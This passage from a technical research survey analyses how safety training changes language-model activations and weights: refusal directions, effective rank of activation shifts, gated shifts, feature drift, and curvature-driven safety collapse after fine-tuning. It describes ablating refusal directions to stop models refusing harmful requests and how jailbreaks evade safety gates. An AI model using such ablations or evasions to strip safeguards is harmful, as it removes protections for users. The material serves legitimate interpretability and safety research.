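|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (10, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Harmful B | (10, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
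| Harmless A | (10, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| Harmless B | (10, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| **Singular values** | 20, 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Effective rank at 95%** | 1 | 2 |

Every shift has a cosine of 0.99 with the mean, and the dominant direction, (1, 0, 0), captures 98% of the total squared length. But the shift along that direction is the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Only the second coordinate separates them, and it becomes visible only after centring (subtracting the mean).

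The 10 in this example could stand for anything that training changed on all prompts alike, such as a chattier tone or a reaction to formatting. We can't identify the cause from a high cosine with the mean or from one large singular value. But if the shift were constant, centring would leave only zeros. A study therefore needs to report the number of directions both before and after centring.

The same problem arises with hidden states. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that safe and unsafe images both had large components along a refusal direction derived from text, because all image inputs shared a component in that direction. After centring, the unsafe images moved towards text prompts that the model refuses, and the safe images moved towards prompts it accepts.

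### The refusal direction

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed

r = (mean hidden state on harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmless prompts)

at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the candidate that performed best in validation tests. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the physical benefits of yoga. Ablating it, which means removing the component of the hidden states along it while the model runs, largely stopped them refusing harmful requests.

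Both tests use only the finished chat model. The refusal direction compares two kinds of prompt in one model, whereas an activation shift compares two models on one prompt. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

r after training − r before training = (mean shift on harmful prompts) − (mean shift on harmless prompts)

If the shift is the same for every prompt, the right-hand side is zero and training leaves the refusal direction unchanged. So if training changed the refusal direction at a given layer, the shift at that layer must have varied with the prompt. The single-direction result for refusal therefore does not support the claim that training adds a single vector.

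### What the chat template adds

Chat models normally receive each prompt inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. The base model that a chat model was trained from has usually seen only plain text. The preprint *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) points out that comparing the two models on their usual inputs mixes the effect of training with the effect of the markers.

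Nakamura compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 200 harmful requests and 200 benign factual questions, recording the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The design has four variants:

- The naive matrix subtracts the base model's state on plain text from the chat model's state on templated text.
- The template-controlled matrix gives both models the templated text.
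- The formatting matrix compares the chat model with itself, with and without the template.
- The difference-in-differences matrix takes the template-controlled shifts on harmful prompts and subtracts the mean template-controlled shift on benign prompts.

The table gives the effective rank at 95% on the harmful prompts, averaged over layers. The counts for the uncentred matrices, except the template-controlled one, are Nakamura's published ratios multiplied by the size of the hidden state.

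| Model | Naive | Formatting | Template-controlled | Template-controlled, centred | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 54 | 12 | 78 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 60 | 17 | 76 | 43 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 40 | 16 | 80 | 59 |

The naive comparison inflates the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. Nakamura attributes this to variation from the formatting, but that may not be the whole explanation, because a larger shared component also lowers the effective rank. In the toy example, changing the 10s to 3s raises the uncentred effective rank from 1 to 3, while the centred rank stays at 2. If a template ends in a fixed marker, as chat templates usually do, matching the templates also gives both models the same last token on every prompt, which could easily enlarge the shared component. Comparing the centred ranks of the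 naive and template-controlled matrices would separate the two explanations, but Nakamura reports a centred rank only for the template-controlled matrix.

### Twelve directions or eighty

At a 95% threshold, the template-controlled shifts have an effective rank of 12 to 17 before centring and 76 to 80 after it. These figures are compatible because they describe different amounts of variation. At an 80% threshold, the uncentred effective rank in the middle layers is 1 for Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 for Qwen. In those layers of Llama and Gemma, one direction, essentially that of the mean shift, accounts for at least 80% of the total squared length. The rest is spread over dozens of directions.

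Raina and colleagues' rank-one result is what we would expect if they did not centre their data. It accurately describes where most of the shift lies, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another.

The uncentred counts look stable. Doubling the prompts from 100 to 200 raised them only from 16 to 17 in a middle layer of Llama and from 22 to 24 in one of Gemma. Nakamura did not repeat this check for the centred counts of 76 to 80. Those cannot exceed 199 with 200 prompts, so they may well rise with more data. They are still far below the count of more than 180 expected for 200 shifts in unrelated random directions. Averaging over layers also hides large differences. In Qwen, the uncentred effective rank was 5 at layer 13 and 49 at layer 24.

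A low effective rank is not specific to safety either. On the benign questions, the template-controlled shifts occupied about 24 directions in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. In Llama and Gemma, matrices built from other contrasts, such as English against French or questions against statements, had ranks 1.9 to 2.7 times as high as those built from the safety prompts. These higher ranks are still only about 1% of the available dimensions.

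Nakamura also tested the measure on a small network with 128 hidden units, where the experiment controlled the size of the change. The effective rank rose from 1 direction for a planted steering vector to about 22 for ordinary fine-tuning, and to between 42 and 51 when an extra term in the loss rewarded higher rank. Two networks with the same rank of about 51 responded differently to ablation. One always gave the safe label after losing 80 directions, while the other gave it only 10% of the time after losing 40. The first network's result is hard to interpret because the safe label was always 0 and the network gave it more often after ablation (100%) than before (86%), so it may simply have defaulted to 0.

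### Recovering the refusal direction from the shift

Nakamura next asked whether the leading direction of each matrix matches the refusal direction defined by Arditi and colleagues. The values below are absolute cosines, averaged over layers:

| Model | Naive | Template-controlled | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
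| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Matching the templates hardly changes the cosine, but subtracting the mean shift on benign prompts raises it from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. Subtraction has the same effect in the toy example, where the leading direction of the two harmful shifts is (10, 1, 0), whose cosine with the safety coordinate is 0.10. Subtracting the mean harmless shift, (10, −1, 0), leaves (0, 2, 1) and (0, 2, −1), whose leading direction is the safety coordinate.

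This result follows partly from the method itself. By the arithmetic above, the mean of the difference-in-differences matrix is the chat model's refusal direction minus the same quantity in the base model. If the base model separates harmful from harmless prompts only weakly, a high cosine is almost guaranteed. The result therefore doesn't independently confirm that safety training adds the refusal direction. It is still evidence against a constant shift, which would have made every entry of the matrix zero. In these models, training shifted harmful and harmless prompts differently. The difference partly aligns with the refusal direction and is much smaller than the shift common to both.

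### Large singular values and causal importance

A direction can account for much of the variation without affecting behaviour, so Nakamura ablated the leading directions of the template-controlled matrix in the chat models and measured the refusal rate on 100 new harmful prompts. With three directions removed, the rate fell from 0.99 to 0.00 in Gemma, from 0.96 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.97 to 0.80 in Llama. Removing three random directions left it at 0.94 or higher in every model. The shift therefore contains directions that affect refusal, although removing three of them had only a modest effect in Llama.

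A direction's singular value did not predict how much removing it would reduce refusals. In Llama, removing the direction with the largest singular value lowered the refusal rate to 0.84, but removing only the second largest left it at 0.99. Removing the top five together left more refusals (0.92) than removing the top three. The singular value measures how far the hidden states moved along a direction, but the effect on refusal depends on how later layers use that direction.

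The refusal rates come from a search for 15 key phrases. Nakamura reports that a language model judge agreed with this method on all 150 Llama answers checked, but also describes seven answers that contained a refusal phrase and complied anyway. The two statements are inconsistent, because a phrase search should have counted those seven as refusals.

### Several directions from one round of safety training

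The base and chat versions of a released model differ by all of the training in between, of which safety is only a part. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, isolated a single round of safety training. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it further to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts each hidden state after training from the one before:

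h_after ≈ W h_before + b

and computed the singular values of W − I, where I is the identity matrix. A constant shift would go entirely into b and leave W − I at zero. The method thus has centring built in, and an effective rank of 1 here means that the shift varies with the input along one direction, which is a different finding from a constant shift.

With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, it was still rising at the last layer, where the one-vector theory should work best. Pan and colleagues suggest that paired preference data produces more varied outputs.

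The interpreted directions are the right singular vectors of W − I. Each right singular vector v, paired with a left singular vector u, contributes a term proportional to u⟨v, h⟩ to the shift, so v is the input feature that triggers the shift and u is the direction in which the state moves. The dominant right singular vector responded mainly to harmful subject matter and, in later layers, predicted refusal with high accuracy. Those with smaller singular values responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as fictional framing or role-play, and raised or lowered the dominant component in later layers. Ablating one of them removed the model's newly learned refusals of one type of jailbreak but left its refusals of other types intact, an effect that counting only the dominant direction would have missed.

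The exact directions are less certain than the general picture. The training set had 2,600 prompts, fewer than the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. If each prompt supplied one hidden state, many matrices W fit the data equally well, and the choice among them affects the singular vectors.

The paper also offers a theorem that every direction in the learned shift contributes to the training objective, but the proof is invalid. It relies on the claim that a model cannot have converged if removing some direction would leave the objective unchanged. A model with such a direction can score just as well as one without it, so there is no contradiction. Under the DPO loss for a single-token pair, for example, movement perpendicular to the preference vector has no effect on the objective.

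### Cones of refusal directions

A finished chat model may also contain more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by gradient descent instead of averaging hidden states. Adding a direction had to make refusal more likely, and ablating it had to suppress refusal without disturbing answers to harmless prompts. They then looked for cones of directions with these properties. A cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N of perpendicular basis vectors in which no coefficient λᵢ is negative. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) span such a cone, (1, 1) must also control refusal, but (1, −1) need not.

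All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller Qwen models did.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Suppose a later layer adds the first coordinate of the hidden state to the second. Ablating the first coordinate before that layer then changes the second after it, although the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues observed such interference and proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the hidden state and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, each new one with a weaker effect than the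 last. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed refusal further, as one would expect if they act partly separately. But they optimised all of the directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

Nakamura calls the centred rank of 76 to 80 consistent with these cones. The connection is weak, because any shift that varies with the prompt leaves a remainder after centring. The cones describe which interventions can control a finished model, while M measures how training moved its hidden states. If a model already had a five-dimensional cone, training could shift every hidden state by the same vector and leave the cone in place.

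Two studies from 2026 show how poorly the geometry of these directions can predict their effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6. That similarity may come from the method, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same average over benign prompts. If three group averages differ from their common centre by perpendicular vectors of equal length, subtracting one from each of the other two gives two directions with a cosine of 0.5.

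Yet adding any of the 11 vectors had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, both for prompts it should refuse and for prompts it should answer. The vectors differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. Ablation had less uniform effects. Ablating the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several kinds of prompt unrelated to safety.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that can both induce and suppress a behaviour. One direction was enough for safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and several different directions each worked alone. This is compatible with a cone, in which any one direction is enough. When a model refused because an instruction told it to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably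 control the refusals.

Their comparison of methods also shows that centring can be the wrong choice. They extracted directions from differences between harmful and harmless prompts, using k-means (cluster averages), uncentred singular vectors and principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean first. On Llama, only the two uncentred methods gave effective control of safety refusals. The mean of these differences is the refusal direction itself, so centring removes it. The mean of before-and-after shifts, however, combines any safety-specific effect with everything else that training changed.

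### Why a control fine-tune is needed

Subtracting the shift on benign prompts removes changes that affect all prompts, but not changes that any fine-tuning of the same kind would have caused. Puri and Prakash (2026) show in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* how misleading these remaining changes can be. They fine-tuned reward models, which score answers from the hidden state at the last token, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions in which the harmful answer was marked as better. They then measured the angle between the hidden states of sound and harmful answers within each model. This angle is not a before-and-after shift, but it can be misread in the same way.

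In the reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the average angle fell from 27.6° to 3.5° (the cosine rose from 0.89 to 0.998). The model also came to prefer the harmful answer in 87.6% of 799 test pairs, up from none. One possible explanation is that the model learned to prefer harmful answers by ceasing to distinguish them from sound advice.

A control shows that the near-parallel hidden states came from the fine-tuning procedure and don't explain the preference for harmful answers. Puri and Prakash trained another copy in the same way on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. The angle between hidden states fell to about 4°, yet this model preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5% of pairs. The harmful training differed by a much smaller change, a rotation of little more than a degree that left the harmful answers slightly closer than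 the sound ones to the vector that computes the score.

Preference training does not always have this effect. DPO on the same harmful pairs widened the angle from 19° to between 51° and 56° in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language model underlying the reward model. No language model was trained on a politeness control, so it is unclear whether the widening depends on the harmful content. The reward-model result is also limited, because nearly every configuration is a single run, both reward models come from one laboratory, and the politer answers also tended to be less specific.

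The equivalent control for activation shifts is a second fine-tune with the same starting model, number of examples and training settings, but with preferences unrelated to safety. None of Nakamura's four variants can replace it, because they all compare the same two released models, and no released version of those chat models had the same training without the safety data.

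## Changes that depend on the input

In the models Nakamura compared, training shifted harmful and harmless prompts differently, so something in those models must distinguish the two. One explanation is that the base model could already tell them apart, and training keeps its features but changes when they are active or what they cause in later layers.

### A shift that switches on for some prompts

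The simplest formula for such a change is a gated shift:

Δh(x) = g(x)·u

The vector u is the same for every prompt. The gate g(x) is a number close to zero on most prompts and large on the ones that training targets.

The shift can also be a linear map of the hidden state, Δh(x) = A h(x). As with rank-1 LoRA, a rank-1 matrix A = u aᵀ gives the shift ⟨a, h(x)⟩u, where the dot product ⟨a, h(x)⟩ acts as the gate. A matrix of higher rank gives a sum of such shifts. Because the dot product is rarely exactly zero, a linear gate shifts the hidden state a little on almost every prompt. A nonlinear gate such as ReLU(⟨a, h(x)⟩ − t) is zero unless the dot product exceeds the threshold t.

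Suppose the hidden state contains a harm score, and compare three ways of raising the log-odds of refusal. A constant shift adds 2.5, a linear gate adds 1.5 times the harm score, and a nonlinear gate adds 3·ReLU(score − 1).

| Prompt | Harm score | Log-odds before | Constant | Linear gate | Nonlinear gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request A | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Harmful request B | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
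| How to kill a Python process | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Tomorrow's weather | 0 | −4 | −1.5 | −4 | −4 |

No constant shift works here, because the shift must be more than 2 for request A and less than 1 for the Python question. Both gates separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and the nonlinear gate does not shift the harmless prompts at all.

A gate can fail if the score it depends on is wrong. If a jailbreak lowers request A's harm score from 3 to 1, the nonlinear gate stays shut and the model complies.

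Like a constant shift, a gated shift has rank 1, but one direction remains after centring.

### Toxic vectors that survive DPO

Feed-forward blocks already contain thousands of gates. Ignoring biases, a block in GPT-2 with input h computes

Σ_i φ(⟨k_i, h⟩) v_i

Each term is one neuron. The key vector k_i determines which inputs activate it, and the value vector v_i is what it adds to the hidden state. The function φ is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

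Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this formula to study how DPO makes GPT-2 medium and Llama-2-7B less toxic. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from hidden states, then looked for value vectors with a similar direction to the classifier's. Several of these vectors raised the logits of insults and obscenities. For DPO, they paired ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences and marked the ordinary ones as better.

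DPO changed how strongly the toxic neurons activated, but left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights in both models had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

In GPT-2, many small changes in earlier layers together moved the hidden state away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. Most of these changes were in neurons that were inactive on the test prompts. GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so a change to its value vector still affects the output, with the sign reversed. For example, if 1,000 value vectors each change by −0.02u and their activations are all −0.1, the hidden state shifts by 2u.

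Lee and colleagues describe this as a consistent linear shift, which resembles the one-vector account. A constant shift before a neuron can become a gated shift after it, so the same model can fit the one-vector account at one point in a layer and the gated account a step later. Suppose the shift lowers ⟨k, h⟩ by 3 for a toxic neuron, using ReLU for simplicity. On a prompt where ⟨k, h⟩ was 2, the activation falls from 2 to 0, and the neuron's contribution changes by −2v. On a prompt where it was −4, the neuron was already inactive, so its contribution does not change.

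The evidence that GPT-2's shift was constant is limited, though. The researchers plotted hidden states along the mean shift, so the plot was guaranteed to show some movement in that direction on average. All the prompts also came from a set chosen to elicit toxic text, so the plot doesn't show whether harmless prompts shifted the same way.

Llama-2 did not show this pattern of changes in earlier layers. Its feed-forward blocks multiply two factors to compute each neuron's activation, and DPO reduced both for the toxic neurons.

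To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues reactivated a few toxic neurons after DPO. In GPT-2, they multiplied seven key vectors by 10. In Llama-2, they either set one of the two factors to 1 for eight neurons or multiplied the other factor by 3. The table gives average toxicity scores from an automatic classifier on 1,199 prompts.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.453 | 0.359 |
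| After DPO | 0.208 | 0.138 |
| After DPO, toxic neurons reactivated | 0.458 | 0.217 or 0.244 |

The GPT-2 result shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text. But a tenfold increase could make them more active than they were before DPO, so the result does not establish that their lower activation caused the whole reduction in toxicity. In Llama-2, reactivating the neurons reversed only 36% or 48% of the reduction, so much of the effect may come from other neurons or from attention.

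A fixed vector also did well on this task. Subtracting the classifier's direction from the last layer of the original GPT-2 lowered toxicity to 0.245, achieving 85% of DPO's reduction. The researchers chose the strength of the subtraction so that the model predicted general text about as well as it did after DPO. Toxicity may be an unusually easy case for a fixed vector, since suppressing the same words on every prompt does little harm.

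### One weight change, different shifts

Fine-tuning can also create a gate by changing which inputs a weight matrix maps to zero. These inputs form the matrix's null space. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, argue from synthetic tasks that safety training changes feed-forward weights so that they project unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space.

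Suppose harmless inputs point along (1, 0), harmful ones point along (0, 1), and the matrix initially copies its input. If training shrinks the second coordinate by 90%, the output for (1, 0) stays the same and that for (0, 1) falls to (0, 0.1). This is a linear gate because the shift is −0.9 times the input's second coordinate, along a fixed direction. A harmful request that a jailbreak has moved to (0.9, 0.4) shifts by only 0.36, so most of it passes through. Later fine-tuning could also unintentionally disturb the gate.

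Attention makes the shift also depend on the other words in the prompt. Jafari and colleagues derive this for MetaSteer, which uses DPO to train low-rank additions to the attention weight matrices. Let z_i be the normalised hidden state at position i, written as a row vector. Position i has a query q_i = z_i W_q, and each position j up to and including i has a key k_j = z_j W_k. The score ⟨q_i, k_j⟩/√d, where d is the number of entries in the query, determines how much position i attends to position j. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the block takes a weighted sum of information from the positions.

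Now change W_q by ΔW_q and W_k by ΔW_k. The query changes by Δq_i = z_i ΔW_q and the key by Δk_j = z_j ΔW_k, so the score changes by

δ_ij = [⟨q_i, Δk_j⟩ + ⟨Δq_i, k_j⟩ + ⟨Δq_i, Δk_j⟩]/√d

Each of the three terms has the form z_i (matrix) z_jᵀ, so they combine into

δ_ij = z_i M z_jᵀ/√d, where M = W_q ΔW_kᵀ + ΔW_q W_kᵀ + ΔW_q ΔW_kᵀ

The matrix M is fixed once training ends, but the change in score depends on both tokens.

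For example, suppose all scores start equal, and M raises the score of a harmful word by 2 and leaves other scores unchanged. Suppose also that a harmful word contributes the vector u and other words contribute nothing.

| Words attended to | Weight on harmful word before | Weight after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful, one harmless | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38u |
| One harmful, three harmless | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.46u |
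| Only harmless words | none | none | 0 |

The models that Jafari and colleagues tested have several attention heads per layer and encode word order by rotating the queries and keys. In these models, M differs between heads and depends on the distance between the two tokens. MetaSteer also changes two other matrices, which determine what information each token contributes. The direct effect of each low-rank addition stays within a few dimensions, but the prompt determines where it falls within them, and later layers can spread it beyond them.

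The proof shows that δ_ij depends on both tokens except in special cases. This alone doesn't guarantee that the attention weights change, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. The weights change only if z_i M z_jᵀ differs between the tokens being compared. The argument applies to any training that changes these matrices, including ordinary DPO, so an exactly constant shift would be a coincidence. But it gives no lower limit on how much the shift varies, so an approximately constant shift remains possible.

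For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues also compared MetaSteer's average shift with a vector from contrastive activation addition. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, than for changes such as how an argument is framed. Kunda and colleagues found a similar pattern with fixed vectors, which worked better for bullet points than for analogies. But comparing averages doesn't measure how much the shift varies between prompts.

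### Old features with new triggers

If training reuses existing features, a description of the base model's features should also work for the chat model. Sparse autoencoders provide such a description. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h(x) ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its activation and b is a constant. If the same dictionary works before and after training, the shift is approximately

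Δh(x) ≈ Σ_i [f_i,after(x) − f_i,before(x)] d_i

This is a sum of gated shifts, with fixed directions and coefficients that depend on the prompt.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested this in *Feature Drift* (2026) on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on the base models and applied them to the chat models. The share of variation left unexplained rose by 7–8 percentage points. About 5 points came from switching to chat data and only 2–3 from switching to the chat model.

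The autoencoders might have transferred well only because training barely changed the hidden states. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens for which the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of all tokens. On these tokens, the features active in both models made up a fraction of 0.1 to 0.5 of the features active in either. With 100 active features in each model, that is about 18 to 67 shared features. They conclude that the main effect of fine-tuning is to change when existing features are active, which they call feature drift.

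But they selected these tokens because the hidden states differed, which partly explains the low overlap. The reconstruction error was also large, at 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' hidden states. An autoencoder trained only on the base model can't identify new features, so any new feature would end up in that error.

A case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B gives more direct evidence. Galichin and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both lists. They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction:

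| Features from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after ablation | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | below 5% |

Ablating the approximation built from the chat model's list worked about as well as ablating the refusal direction. The features in that list come from the base model's dictionary, so directions that existed before chat training are enough to control much of refusal. However, the approximation has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The researchers also gave the two models different prompt formats and read the hidden states at different tokens, so formatting may account for some of the difference between the lists.

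Other findings also suggest that training reuses features. Galichin and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning amplified existing "misaligned persona" features, and another which found that a base model already has a direction for backtracking during reasoning. They also cite evidence for new features, including ones for tool use and apologies. That evidence comes from crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models. The pressure to use few features can make a crosscoder falsely show a shared feature as specific to one model. Training could both reuse features and create new ones, and how much each contributes is an open question.

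### Six training methods compared

The shift may also depend on the training method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three instruction-tuned models, in each case training only low-rank additions to the attention weights.

They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Its input was the hidden state for one answer minus the hidden state for the other. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer, in per cent:

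| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 84.4 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| DPO | 80.3 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| ORPO | 78.6 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| SimPO | 84.6 | 89.1 | 76.6 |
| PPO | 84.7 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 94.6 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| KTO | 95.8 | 97.0 | 92.2 |

This is a useful test of the one-vector account, although Sinha and colleagues do not present it as one. If training adds the same vector c to the hidden states for both answers, c cancels when one state is subtracted from the other, so a constant shift at every layer cannot change the probe's accuracy.

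The large gains for KTO and GRPO are hard to interpret, because the researchers drew the probe's data from the version of the dataset that matched each training method. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so its version did not contain pairs. DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, used the same version. On Llama and Qwen, the probe's accuracy differs by more than 4 points between these two methods, so at least one of them must have shifted the hidden states by an amount that depended on the input. On SmolLM3, the accuracies are almost the same.

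ORPO's results may reflect damage to the model. ORPO used a learning rate ten times DPO's, and Llama's score on a test of general conversation fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10.

Sinha and colleagues also used crosscoders to explain the losses. They conclude that DPO rotates features that the two models share, while ORPO weakens them. This evidence is much weaker than the probe results, because about 95% of the crosscoders' features never became active. In a separate analysis with sparse autoencoders, they report feature numbers, such as 15,132, that exceed the stated dictionary size of 4,096.

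### Middle layers or late layers

Raina and colleagues place alignment in the last layers of Llama-2-7B, starting at about layer 22 of 32. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) places it in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. Chaudhury used activation patching, which runs two models on the same text and replaces one model's hidden states at a single layer with the other's. The remaining layers then process the new hidden states as usual.

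Chaudhury patched hidden states from the instruction-tuned model into the base model, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Patching the middle layers increased the log-probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, while patching early or late layers had little effect. He also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer, and only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient.

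But that coefficient was −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 predicted a smaller gain. The small effect in late layers is also puzzling, because if the patch covers every position, replacing the final layer's output should reproduce the tuned model's predictions almost exactly. A small effect there would mean that the tuned model hardly favours the preferred answers more than the base model does, and that the large effect in the middle layers comes from combining two halves that were never trained together.

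The study also covers only one pair of models, and the text describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned while a figure labels it DPO. Chaudhury reports that four singular directions reproduce nearly all of the effect, but gives their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 0.986 in another. These directions come from the tuned model's hidden states rather than from the shift, so they do not measure the rank of what training changed.

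Both locations could be right, since a shift that begins at a middle layer can still be present at the last one. Raina and colleagues measured where the hidden states differ, while patching measures where a replacement changes the answer.

Where the changes occur may also depend on how the model was trained. Lee and colleagues contrast the small changes they found throughout GPT-2 with the late-layer "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues had earlier found after fine-tuning on synthetic tasks. They suggest that DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model spreads the changes out, but they did not test this. Varying the penalty's strength, β, would test it directly. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, the probe worked best at layer 11 before training, layer 13 after DPO and layer 24 after KTO, although the layer where a probe works best is not necessarily the one that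 training changed most.

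## Safety-sensitive directions in the weights and why later training disturbs them

Developers often train an aligned model further on data that contain no harmful answers, such as mathematics problems, and find that it then refuses fewer dangerous requests. One explanation is that some weight changes affect safety behaviour much more than others, and ordinary training may make the changes that weaken it.

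### Which weight changes matter for safety

The Fisher information matrix measures how much a small change in the weights alters a model's output probabilities. For weights θ it is

F = E[ ∇log π_θ(y | x) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)ᵀ ]

where the average runs over safety prompts x and the model's own answers y. If we change the weights by a small Δθ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new answers is about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

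Suppose a toy model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt are 3w₁ plus a constant, so w₂ has no effect. If the model refuses with probability p, the top-left entry of F is 9p(1 − p) and its other entries are zero. At p = 0.5 the top-left entry is 2.25, so changing w₁ by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.011, and changing w₂ produces none.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety-sensitive subspace as the span of the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is a curvature that determines how steeply the divergence rises as the weights move along its eigenvector. In the toy model, the subspace with d = 1 is the w₁ axis.

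F also depends on how the model currently behaves. If the toy model refuses with probability 0.99, the top-left entry falls from 2.25 to 0.089, although w₁ affects the log-odds as much as before.

### What a random update would do

As a baseline, Springer and colleagues prove that if later training moved a model's n weights in a random direction, an average of d/n of the update's squared length would lie in any given d-dimensional subspace. For an update of length 1, the squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n, and d of them average d/n in total. With 7 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that share is 1 part in 70 million, so the component inside the subspace is only 0.012% as long as the whole update.

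If real updates followed the random model, harmless training would almost never damage safety. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which it does, sometimes within five gradient steps, and conclude that the random model does not describe real updates.

However, the baseline is reassuring only if d is tiny. They also cite a finding that removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety behaviour. If the sensitive subspace took up 3% of the dimensions, a random update would put 3% of its squared length there, so its component in the subspace would be about 17% as long as the whole update.

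### How curvature can produce drift

Springer and colleagues' main result concerns training that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive subspace and bends towards it. They model training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The weights first move with velocity −g. The gradient changes as they move, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg. After time t,

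Δθ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

Suppose g has no component in the sensitive subspace, and the component of Hg there has length γ. The drift into the subspace is then about γt²/2. If every direction in the subspace has a curvature of at least λ, the safety loss from this drift is at least

½ λ (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. If g had a component of length c in the subspace, the drift would initially grow as ct and the loss as λc²t²/2.

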